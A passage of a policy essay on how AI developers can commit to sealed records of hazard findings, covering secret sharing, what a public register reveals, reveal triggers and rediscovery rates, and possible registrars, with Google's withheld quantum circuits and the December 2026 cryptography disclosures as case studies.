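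The same sums for other arrangements show what a designer gains and loses by changing the threshold:

| Shares needed | Key leaks | Nobody can recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8% |

Requiring shares from three of five custodians makes both leaks and failures to open the record less likely than relying on a single custodian. Requiring four shares instead of three would make leaks about a hundred times rarer, but the custodians would then fail to open the record about one time in twelve.

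These figures depend heavily on the custodians failing independently. If all five store their shares with the same software, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every share, the chance of a leak rises from 0.008% to about 1%. If three custodians rely on one funder, and there is a 5% chance that it withdraws and they close, the chance that nobody can open the record rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%.

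Custodians may also be subject to the same law. If three of them are in one country, a single court order or secrecy law could force them to open the record or stop them from opening it. The developer should therefore choose custodians with different software, countries and sources of money, even if this means accepting some that are less reliable. It should not hold three of the shares itself, or pay three custodians in a way that lets it threaten their income.

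The scheme also weakens over time. If the 2% is an annual risk, each custodian has about an 18% chance of leaking its share within ten years, and the chance that at least three do so is about 4.6%. Custodians can stop leaks from accumulating by refreshing their shares. Together they generate a random formula whose value at zero is 0, such as 5x + x², and each custodian adds its own value of the formula to its old share. The key is still 9, but a share stolen before the refresh cannot be combined with shares issued after it. With a refresh every year, a thief would need three shares from the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.08%. This works only if custodians delete their old shares, and they cannot easily prove that they have.

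### A second target for thieves

A developer might object that any deposit gives thieves another place to look, and this is a strong objection if a custodian holds a readable copy. If the developer and the custodian each have a 2% chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks is about 4%, twice the risk without a deposit. If opening the record takes three of five custodians, each with the same 2% chance, the total risk is about 2.01%, because nearly all of it still comes from the developer's own copy.

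That small increase again assumes independence. An intelligence service that can break into one custodian could probably break into several, and would have good reason to try if the same five held the keys to every AI company's hazard findings. The developer may reasonably decide that even a small extra risk is too much for the most dangerous material.

The developer could deposit a description and keep the dangerous artefact itself, such as an attack program or the model's weights. The description would state the claim, the test, the result and the severity rating, and include a hash of the artefact. Someone who stole the description would learn what the developer had found, but not how to reproduce it. This offers less protection when the idea itself is dangerous, as it might be if the description named a cipher and the kind of weakness in it.

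The drawback is that the developer can still refuse to produce the artefact, or delete it and blame an accident. The custodians could then open the description and show what the developer had claimed, but nobody could test whether the claim was true.

If the developer later loses the artefact or refuses to produce it, the custodians may have only its description. An evaluator can make up for much of this by testing the artefact beforehand on the developer's premises, as with weights that a developer has to delete. The evaluator's signed report goes into the deposit with the description, so the custodians can still open an outsider's account of whether the artefact worked.

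What a developer deposits should depend on the finding. The danger from an ordinary software flaw is usually short-lived, so depositing everything adds little risk. A method that could help someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so depositing only the description and an evaluator's report seems better. For findings between these extremes, a developer could sort its material into tiers, as IBBIS does, and give each tier its own key and threshold. For example, opening the description might require any two of five custodians, the transcripts three, and the attack itself four.

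## What publishing a commitment gives away

Publishing a commitment to a sealed record shows that the developer had something to seal, even if nobody opens or steals the record. For some findings, that alone could be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists many ways true information can cause harm, and two of them matter here. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb works makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a promising way of doing harm, even if the facts are already public. This helps adversaries by narrowing the many options they have to consider.

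Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. A developer that announces a finding but refuses to describe it therefore tells adversaries that something is possible and worth hiding.

### The quantum circuits that Google withheld

In mid-2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography by about a factor of ten. This cryptography protects web traffic, private messages and cryptocurrencies. No quantum computer is yet large enough to break it, so defenders use estimates of the resources an attack would need to judge how soon they must replace the cryptography. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he planned to publish as usual and, for the first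 time, met objections.

The team compromised. It would publish the costs, withhold the circuits (the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run) and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the circuits exist without seeing them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, did this at the end of March. They published a SHA-256 hash of each circuit and proved that a checking program had accepted the circuit behind it. The program works as follows:

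1. It hashes the secret circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs, so that the team could not simply pick easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
4. It confirms that the circuit stays within the published limits on its size.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have had at most a 2^−130 chance of passing.

The checking program had bugs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used them to forge a proof of a circuit that needed impossibly few resources. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect the company's scientific claims. The second version of Google's paper also gave new hashes for the same circuits, because the team had switched from hashing the program's internal copy of each circuit to hashing the circuit's file.

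On 1 June, about two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher published complete circuits that need similar resources in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. One of those papers, published four months before the proofs, explained how to multiply numbers with fewer qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. It was about a different algorithm, but multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources in the withheld circuits. Gidney had not expected the circuits to stay secret until the end of the year.

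A public contest soon went further. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe how more than 100 people and their AI agents competed from late May to build the cheapest circuit for the same step of the attack. By 26 July, the best score was more than 50% below Google's, though the contest's task was slightly easier. A version adapted to the full attack was still cheaper than the earlier circuits. The table counts qubits and Toffoli gates, the costly operations that largely determine how long the attack takes:

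| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The comparison is rough because the groups count resources differently and Google published only upper limits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which presents another set of circuits that use fewer resources, still describes Google's actual resource counts as undisclosed.

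### Did the announcement speed up the rediscovery?

In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson had predicted that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. But nobody knows when Schrottenloher would have found one without the announcement. In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) notes that Schrottenloher had already co-written a paper on the same problem. Trail of Bits used another team's preprint, which appeared only days after Google's paper and so was probably under way before it.

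The timing is also weak evidence. Google's multiplication paper had been public for four months when the announcement was made, and the rediscovery came two months later. If the announcement made no difference and the rediscovery was equally likely at any point in those six months, it still had a one-in-three chance of falling in the last two. A useful estimate would need many cases, and software flaws are a better place to look for them.

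Google's paper also revealed more than the existence of a solution. Babbush and colleagues admit that their proof "does leak two pieces of information" about the method, though they considered neither surprising. Schrottenloher, whose earlier paper had used a very different technique, writes that Google's paper was explicit about using a standard form of the attack. This may have helped Schrottenloher choose an approach. The published resource figures were also a clue. Trail of Bits calculated that one well-known method needs 512 extra qubits, which anyone using it would have had to eliminate to stay within Google's limits.

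### Gidney's arguments against announcing

After the rediscovery, Gidney concluded "We should just publish openly" and gave three reasons.

The first is that an announcement attracts competitors. A team that claims to have a solution and won't share it draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so wide attention could multiply the number of people working on one problem by a hundred, and one of them would be likely to find the answer. The contest supports the claim that an announcement draws attention, since Gidney says its organisers created it as a direct consequence of Google's paper. But its entrants also built on published methods, including the one that Schrottenloher used, so the announcement doesn't explain all of their progress.

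This argument mostly fails for a bare hash, which names no problem for anyone to work on. The contest also needed a score to beat and a way to test entries, which Google's paper supplied and a hash would not. Even a full announcement would matter less where many people are already searching, as they are for software flaws and ways around the safeguards on AI models. One more claim is unlikely to multiply their number by a hundred.

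An announcement can also give well-meaning researchers a reason to repeat the work. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* called for independent teams to reproduce Google's estimates, because only one team could verify a claim that was shaping security plans worldwide. The consultancy objected that the proof covered one step of the attack and left outsiders unable to look for errors or improvements in the circuits. If a developer announces a dangerous finding without showing the evidence, defenders will probably try to reproduce it, and some may publish what they find.

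Gidney's second argument is that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find. Researchers hesitate to spend months on a problem that may have no solution, and a credible announcement removes that doubt. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a much cheaper attack exists, and a 50% chance that the team would find it if it does. The chance of success is 5%, so the project is worthwhile only if success is worth at least 20 times the cost. A credible announcement that the attack exists raises the chance of success to 50%, and the project is then worthwhile if success is worth at least twice the cost.

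The announcement has this effect only if it is specific and credible. A bare hash is neither, since the sealed record could concern anything or be empty. But anything the developer adds to make the hash more convincing, such as a title, a proof or an evaluator's endorsement, also gives others more reason to search for the finding.

The third argument is that an announcement shows criminals or hostile governments whom to coerce. If few people know a secret and it is valuable enough, someone may use force to get it. Bostrom calls this danger to the people who know the secret a knowing-too-much hazard. Gidney considers it most serious in a world that already has large quantum computers, where a thief could use the circuits at once. Many hazard findings from AI developers could also be used immediately.

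This argument applies to a bare hash better than the other two do, because a register normally names whoever made the commitment. For a leading AI developer, the extra danger is probably small, since thieves will assume it holds dangerous findings anyway. The danger could be much greater for a small laboratory or a single researcher. A register should in any case list organisations and leave out the names of the staff who made the finding.

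### Google's case for a partial announcement

Babbush and colleagues argue that silence is dangerous too, because defenders who overestimate the computing resources an attack requires may delay replacing vulnerable cryptography, which is slow and difficult work. Publishing the circuits could give attackers a blueprint. Publishing the resource estimates without evidence could also do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsubstantiated estimates can themselves be an attack on the system. They urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too.

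The announcement reached defenders. Symbolic Software criticised the evidence but still advised all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. The complete circuits, however, would probably have persuaded the company at least as well. Aaronson compared Google's decision to the one made by Frisch and Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and said that decades of experience favoured publishing.

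Google's reasons support warning people, which a bare hash does not do. A developer should therefore decide separately whether to announce a finding and whether to commit to a record of it. Once it decides to announce the finding, adding a hash creates almost no further hazard.

In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. These details help defenders decide what to do, but they also shorten a rival's search. The statement contains no hash, but publishing one with a secret nonce on the same day would have revealed nothing more about the weaknesses.

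How much a developer gains from secrecy depends on how long the danger takes to fix. Two months of secrecy would cover Anthropic's new 30-day limit for critical software flaws, but would not be long enough to replace widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after their statement, and other organisations may take much longer.

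### What outsiders can learn from a register

A developer that publishes hashes without any announcement still leaves a pattern for outsiders to study.

Outsiders can count the published hashes. Suppose a developer registers an average of two findings a month, at random times. It would register seven or more in a single month only about once in 18 years. If seven hashes appear just after the developer finishes training a new model, outsiders can reasonably guess that the model is dangerous in some new way.

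They can also compare the dates with other events, such as an urgent software update or a meeting with officials. Anthropic and OpenAI refused to publish "exact discovery timelines" for their cryptographic findings. Neither company explained why, but a date might show which unreleased model made a discovery, and so how capable a rival's model would have to be to repeat it.

People also guess at what they aren't told. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, expected the US government's warning of 2 December, which named no algorithm, to feed rumours that were already days old. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, suspects that much of the early talk came from a misreading of Aaronson, who had said that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major findings. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws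 Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin briefly rose and fell on the day of the companies' statement. Publishing a few new hashes that week could have started further rumours, whatever the hashes committed to.

A hash does not reveal the size of the record, but an encrypted deposit is about as long as the record. A file of 50 kilobytes is probably a written description, while one of 500 gigabytes may contain a model's weights. The register should therefore not list file sizes. To hide the exact sizes from custodians too, the developer can pad each file to the next power of two, which at most doubles the storage.

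The names in an entry can reveal its subject. If the register lists a biosecurity organisation such as IBBIS as the custodian, readers will assume that the finding concerns biology. Listing an evaluator that tests only hacking skills would likewise suggest that the finding concerns hacking. A developer could avoid this by using the same general-purpose custodians for every record and leaving specialist evaluators off the public entry.

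### Hiding the pattern

The simplest remedy is to publish on fixed days. If a developer updates the register on the first of every month, even when it has nothing to add, outsiders cannot link an entry to a particular day. But the developer can still rewrite a finding of 2 March until 1 April, after seeing how events turned out. It can prevent this by having an outside service time-stamp the record's hash on 2 March and keeping the signed stamp private until it opens the commitment.

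A developer can hide the number of entries by publishing only the root of a Merkle tree. But readers then cannot tell whether the tree holds both a prediction and its opposite, unless the developer uses a fixed table of models and tests. The tree should be the same size every month, because the number of hashes needed to open an entry shows roughly how many entries there are.

The developer can also add dummy entries, which are commitments to records that contain no finding. These work best if they bring each month's total to a fixed number. If the total is always ten, a month with two findings and eight dummies looks the same as one with seven findings and three dummies. If the developer instead added eight dummies every month, the total would rise from 10 to 15 between those two months.

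A developer that uses dummies can dismiss an embarrassing entry as one for as long as the entry stays sealed. Each record should therefore state whether it is a dummy, so that the developer cannot change its answer later. Someone still has to check these labels, but if the developer opened all its dummies at the end of the year, readers could count the real findings. For example, 96 dummies out of 120 entries would leave 24. An evaluator could instead inspect the records privately and confirm only that the developer had labelled them correctly.

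Commitments to the results of tests that found nothing hide the number of dangerous findings better than dummy commitments do. If a developer commits to a result for every planned test, the number of entries reveals how many tests it planned but not how many found a hazard. The catch-all entry for each model likewise hides whether the developer discovered anything outside the planned tests.

### Public or confidential entries

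The most secretive option is to let only the registrar see the entries. Competitors and thieves then learn nothing from the register, though the registrar itself becomes a target. But the public has to trust the registrar's dates, and cannot object when a developer refuses to open an entry, because it doesn't know the entry exists. A registrar under pressure could also delete or back-date an entry.

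The registrar can remove much of this need for trust by publishing, on fixed days, a single root that covers every developer's entries. It gives each developer the hashes that link its own entry to the root. Outsiders can't see who made an entry or how many there are, but once a developer opens its record, anyone can check that the root published on that date covers it. The registrar cannot backdate an entry, and a developer that kept its hashes can prove that a deleted entry once existed. This does not help if the registrar and the developer agree to hide an entry.

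For software flaws, public entries seem better. Anthropic's ledger already has thousands of them, so an attacker learns very little from one more, and outsiders have used the public list to count overdue findings. A developer may register only one or two mathematical weaknesses or biological hazards a year, so each public entry would stand out. Confidential entries under a shared public root suit these findings better, provided the registrar must report any refusal to open one. The registrar could also publish each developer's yearly total after a delay of perhaps two years, when the number would reveal less about current models.

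## When the finding should be revealed

A reveal trigger is a date or event that requires the developer to open the record. The developer should choose its triggers when it makes the commitment and give them to the registrar. A promise to open the record "when it is safe" commits the developer to very little, because it can always argue that opening is not yet safe. The public entry should show only the dates, since a trigger such as "when browser makers have fixed the flaw" would reveal the subject of the finding.

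### How much to open

An opening need not be a publication. A trigger can require any of four openings, listed here from the least revealing to the most:

- **A notice:** the public learns the date of the finding and its severity rating.
- **An opening to the registrar:** the registrar checks the record against the commitment and can judge whether other triggers have occurred.
- **An opening to vetted experts:** they read the record under an agreement not to publish it, and can repeat the tests or work on defences.
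- **Full publication:** anyone can read and check the record.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has published early notices of the flaws it reports since July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the end of the 90-day deadline, but keep the technical details private until later. The notices were mainly meant to help companies that build other firms' code into their products. For example, a phone maker that knows of an unfixed flaw in a chip's driver can prepare to pass the fix on to users.

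Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, worried that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products. Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the worry about competitors some support. On 3 November 2026, it listed 44 unfixed flaws still within the deadline, 33 of them in Apple's products. But it also listed six past the deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest were 20 weeks late.

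Willis argues that Project Zero's notices, which name the affected software but omit the severity of the flaw, do not help attackers, because everyone expects complex software to have flaws. Naming a pathogen or a cipher, however, would tell attackers where to look, so a notice about a more dangerous finding should give the severity without naming the subject.

### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can observe it | Who can manipulate it | How it fails |
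|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone | The developer, when it picks the date | The finding is still dangerous on that date |
| A fix or safeguard | The maintainer, and usually the public | The maintainer, by stalling or by calling a partial fix complete | No fix ever comes, or users do not install it |
| Independent rediscovery | The second finder and anyone it tells | The developer, by denying that the findings match | The second finder keeps quiet |
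| Use by attackers | Victims and investigators | Victims, by hiding an attack | Nobody notices the attack |
| Public models reach the same capability | Whoever tests the models | The tester, through the prompts and the number of attempts | A weak test misses what users can do |
| A legal order | The court and the parties, sometimes nobody else | Governments | Another court forbids the opening |
| The developer's closure or sale | Everyone, though often late | The developer, by moving its staff and files without a formal sale | The files or keys disappear first |

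#### Dates and fixes

Every record needs an opening date, because a date is the only trigger that is certain to occur. Other triggers can bring the opening forward or, within limits, delay it. Google Project Zero (2019) uses both a date and a fix as triggers. If the maintainer releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. A flaw fixed on day 20 therefore becomes public on day 50. One fixed on day 80 becomes public on day 110, which gives the maintainer 20 more days than leaving it unfixed would. If a fix is due within 14 days of the deadline, the team may wait for it but still publishes by day 120.

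The team adopted deadlines because many fixes had taken more than six months without them, and some had never arrived. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws when no fix was available. It also lists every exception it has made, 10 in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws. The list lets readers tell a deliberate delay from neglect, which they could not do with Anthropic's overdue entries.

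Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Google Project Zero considers a public change to the source code usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study such changes. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, pointed out in a mailing-list discussion that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch. Keeping a record sealed after the fix is public therefore protects users less than it once did.

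#### Rediscovery and attacks

A register of hashes cannot show that two developers have sealed the same finding, because each uses its own nonce and wording, which makes the hashes unrelated. Someone has to read both records, and needs a rule for deciding whether they match. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether cheap AI models can find known flaws again, provides a strict rule. Two reports match only if they identify the same faulty code path, root cause, condition for an attack and harm. A protocol could adopt this rule for software flaws before any dispute arises.

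Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of flaws. CyberScoop reports that Garrity counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. If only an attack could trigger a reveal, nearly every record would stay sealed. But when an attack occurs, defenders need the details quickly, and Google Project Zero cuts its disclosure deadline from 90 days to seven.

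#### Public models

Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous capability, a developer has little reason to hide that its own model has it. An evaluator could check for this by running the developer's sealed test on each new public model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, notes that government evaluators already track how quickly downloadable models catch up with the leading ones.

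The trigger must specify what the evaluator tells the model and how many attempts it allows. Simecek and colleagues tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that a more elaborate AI system had found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, but the researchers had told it which files to examine. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one. A developer that wanted to keep its record sealed could run each model once, with no hints, and report that public models could not yet reproduce its findings.

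Even after public models catch up, publishing an attack could help people who would never have thought to ask for it. When this trigger is met, the developer should therefore reveal the claim and the score, but not necessarily the attack.

#### Orders, closures and sales

A court order or a bankruptcy does not make a finding safer to publish, so neither should lead automatically to publication. A court can appoint an expert to read the record in private. A developer that is closing or being sold should notify the registrar beforehand, and any buyer should take over its obligations. If there is no buyer, the record can pass to the custodians, but only if the developer has already made a deposit.

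### How long secrets lasted before AI

If others will soon rediscover a finding, keeping it secret does little good. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often software flaws are rediscovered, and their results were very different.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. Each exploit attacked a flaw that had no public fix at the time. In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile. The share was 0.87% in the median 90-day period and about 40% over the full 14 years.

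*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a cryptography library. Of these flaws, 12.7% were reported by at least two independent parties. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

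Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's low figures. They found rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android three months after the first report, which are 11 to 23 times RAND's 90-day figure.

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart estimated how often the public finds flaws that a skilled private group has kept for its own use. Herr and colleagues estimated how often any two parties report the same flaw, and many of the flaws in their data may have been easier to find. Ablon and Bogart's RAND dataset is also small and secret, while most of the other data are open to inspection.

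Both studies probably undercount rediscoveries, because criminals and spies do not report what they find. Herr and colleagues also had to stop counting once a fix was public, and maintainers do not always record duplicates. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. A smaller error inflates the count, since some people report a flaw several times under different names to collect extra rewards.

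Part of the disagreement comes from RAND's use of medians. Suppose the rediscovery rates in four quarters are 0%, 0%, 1% and 9%. The median is 0.5%, but the mean is 2.5%. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that shorter periods push the median towards zero, because many of them have no rediscoveries.

In the report's survival analysis of 127 exploits, the median life was 5.07 years. At a constant rate, outsiders would have found about 13% a year, close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. The analysis leaves out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and this raises the rate somewhat. Even so, anyone who uses 5.76% to justify a long period of secrecy is relying on the most reassuring yearly figure in the report.

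### The chance that a finding is still unique

If others rediscover a share q of findings each year, the chance that a particular finding is still unique after t years is (1 − q)^t. The table treats the 12.7% from *Taking Stock* as a yearly rate and adds an assumed rate of 50%, about four times as high:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 89% | 74% | 55% |
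| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 87% | 76% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

A finding has a better than even chance of staying unique for a decade at the lowest rediscovery rate, but an even chance of staying unique for one year at the highest. A developer with many findings should also expect others to rediscover some of them early. If it holds 20, each with a 5.76% chance of rediscovery in a year, there is a 69% chance that someone rediscovers at least one that year.

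The formula assumes that the rate of rediscovery stays constant. The early cluster of duplicates in *Taking Stock* suggests that easy flaws are rediscovered first, so a finding that nobody else has made in the first few months may stay undiscovered for longer than the formula predicts. Better search tools shorten that time, and AI models have improved greatly since 2017.

### Rediscovery now that AI finds flaws

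In 2026, several maintainers said different people were reporting the same flaws to them. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said this was happening within the few days it takes to add a fix. Bagnall estimated in May that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

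Bagnall's estimate was a rough impression from one project and gave no time period. If a third of flaws were rediscovered every 90 days, the yearly rate would be 1 − (2/3)^(365/90), or about 81%. Popular open-source programs attract many people with similar tools, so their rediscovery rates are probably higher than average.

Duplicates also appeared at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May. Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, found that most contestants had used AI agents. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), two successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code relied on flaws the organisers already knew about.

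Experimental results are more mixed. In HoF-Bench, the ten cheap models together found 85 of the 95 flaws. However, Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the company whose AI system first found these flaws, and knowing the right file is a large advantage. The models also did much worse on programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. With a short briefing on the code, there were still 11 flaws that every model missed, nine of them in C.

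*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested public models in May on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, although the researchers again supplied the file. Stronger models have come out since. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 AI agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated with one another and agents that worked separately found largely different flaws. So AI tools searching the same code do not all find the same flaws.

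None of this evidence gives a yearly rate of rediscovery, but it suggests that someone else is now much more likely to find the same flaw in popular code than in 2017. This supports Anthropic's decision to shorten its deadlines. If only an unreleased model can find a flaw, the rate may stay low until a public model catches up and then rise sharply. A developer should therefore reconsider its sealed flaws both on fixed dates and whenever a much stronger model becomes public.

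### Findings that may never be safe to publish

A disclosure deadline for a software flaw works because it gives someone who can fix the flaw a reason to hurry. If a developer finds a method that would help someone make a biological weapon, there may be nobody to pressure. Better screening of DNA orders or a new vaccine might reduce the danger, but neither would work like a patch, and a vaccine could take years. A general attack on AI safeguards may pose the same problem if it works on models that people have already downloaded, because the models' developers cannot recall those copies.

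Google Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws does not apply to these findings either. The team argues that publication barely helps attackers because a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, attackers have other flaws to choose from, and a fix usually follows soon. A biological method might be the one part an attacker lacks, with no substitute and no fix coming soon.

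Software also has a few lasting flaws. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that the maker no longer updates. But the danger fades as users replace the product.

#### Review and renewal

For a finding that may stay dangerous indefinitely, the fixed date should require a review rather than publication. The review could work as follows:

1. When the developer makes the commitment, it sets a date for the first review, perhaps a year later.
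2. The registrar appoints reviewers, most of whom have no ties to the developer, and they read the record in private.
3. The reviewers check whether anyone has published the finding, whether public models can reproduce it, what defences now exist and whether any part of the record has become safe to open.
4. They publish the record, open part of it, or renew the secrecy until a new date.
5. If they renew it, they publish a short reason, such as "no practical defence exists", and seal a full explanation under its own hash.

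The sealed explanation lets later reviewers see whether the earlier ones judged well. It also makes the same excuse harder to repeat indefinitely, especially if some of the reviewers change each time. The registrar could publish how many times each record was renewed, or only the totals if the entries are confidential.

If a review is overdue, the registrar should announce this and order the record opened to vetted experts. The record should not become public by default, because the danger may be unchanged. But if it stayed sealed without comment, a developer could keep it secret by obstructing the review.

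The rediscovery formula can help set the interval between reviews. If q is the annual chance of rediscovery, an interval of at most ln 0.9 / ln(1 − q) years keeps the chance of an unnoticed rediscovery between reviews to 10% or less. This is about 21 months at RAND's rate of 5.76%, nine months at 12.7% and eight weeks at 50%. Neither of the 2017 studies covers biology, so any rate for a biological finding is a guess.

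#### Opening to experts only

Some records may only ever be revealed to a small group of experts. For a biological finding, the experts could include people who design vaccines or screen DNA orders, since they could use it to prepare defences. IBBIS already shares withheld data this way. Rediscovery by one other laboratory would be a good reason to open a record to these experts but not to publish it, because publication would give everyone a dangerous method that only two groups hold.

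Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If 50 people read a record and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The developer should therefore open the description first and give the method only to people who need it for their work.

A developer can be held to its claim even if the method stays secret permanently. The public can still see a notice with the date and severity, and an evaluator can state whether the record matches the commitment and whether the finding is real. However, people outside the group have to trust the evaluator, perhaps permanently.

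Time-lock encryption, which makes a file readable after a set time without anyone's permission, would prevent a developer from delaying the reveal forever. But it guarantees release even if that has become dangerous, so a developer should use it only for findings that are certain to be harmless by the set time.

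## Whether regulators, safety institutes or evaluators could act as registrars

Reviews and reveal triggers work only if a registrar outside the company keeps track of them. No organisation does all of this for AI hazard findings, but several regulators and evaluators already do parts of it.

### What the job involves

| Task | What the registrar does | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes in the commitment, and sometimes the record itself | A secure channel that developers will use |
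| Date | Includes the commitment in a time-stamped public root | Very little, since outsiders can check the root |
| Inspect | Reads the record and may repeat the test | Experts in the hazard, and access to the model |
| Attest | States publicly what it has confirmed | Freedom to publish, and a reputation for candour |
| Keep | Preserves the register for decades | Stable funding |
| Enforce | Demands an overdue record | Legal power |

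These tasks call for different kinds of organisation. A time-stamping service can date a commitment to a biological finding without any expertise in biology. A court can order a commitment to be opened but may be unable to tell whether the file describes a real attack.

Six tests are useful for comparing candidates:

- **Legal power:** can it require a developer to register a finding and later to open the record?
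- **Confidentiality:** can it refuse a public-records request, and can it stop its staff from exploiting what they read?
- **Technical skill:** could its staff tell a real finding from an inflated one?
- **Independence:** does it gain if a finding stays secret, and who pays its bills?
- **Security:** could it keep out a foreign intelligence service?
- **Reach:** would developers in other countries file with it, and would their governments believe it?

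A registrar that only timestamps hashes can still be adequate if it does badly on most of these tests, because it holds nothing worth stealing. The tests matter much more if it also reads or stores the records.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In December 2026 two governments vouched for a finding that they would not describe, and the public had no register to consult.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that tests AI models.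 *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, states that all three companies paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had done so by October and Google in November.

The public learned of the findings over about a week:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards |
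| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use |
| 3 December | Britain's cyber agency confirms the discovery, and bitcoin falls by almost 14% |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI state that their researchers found the weaknesses |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering limits on such research |

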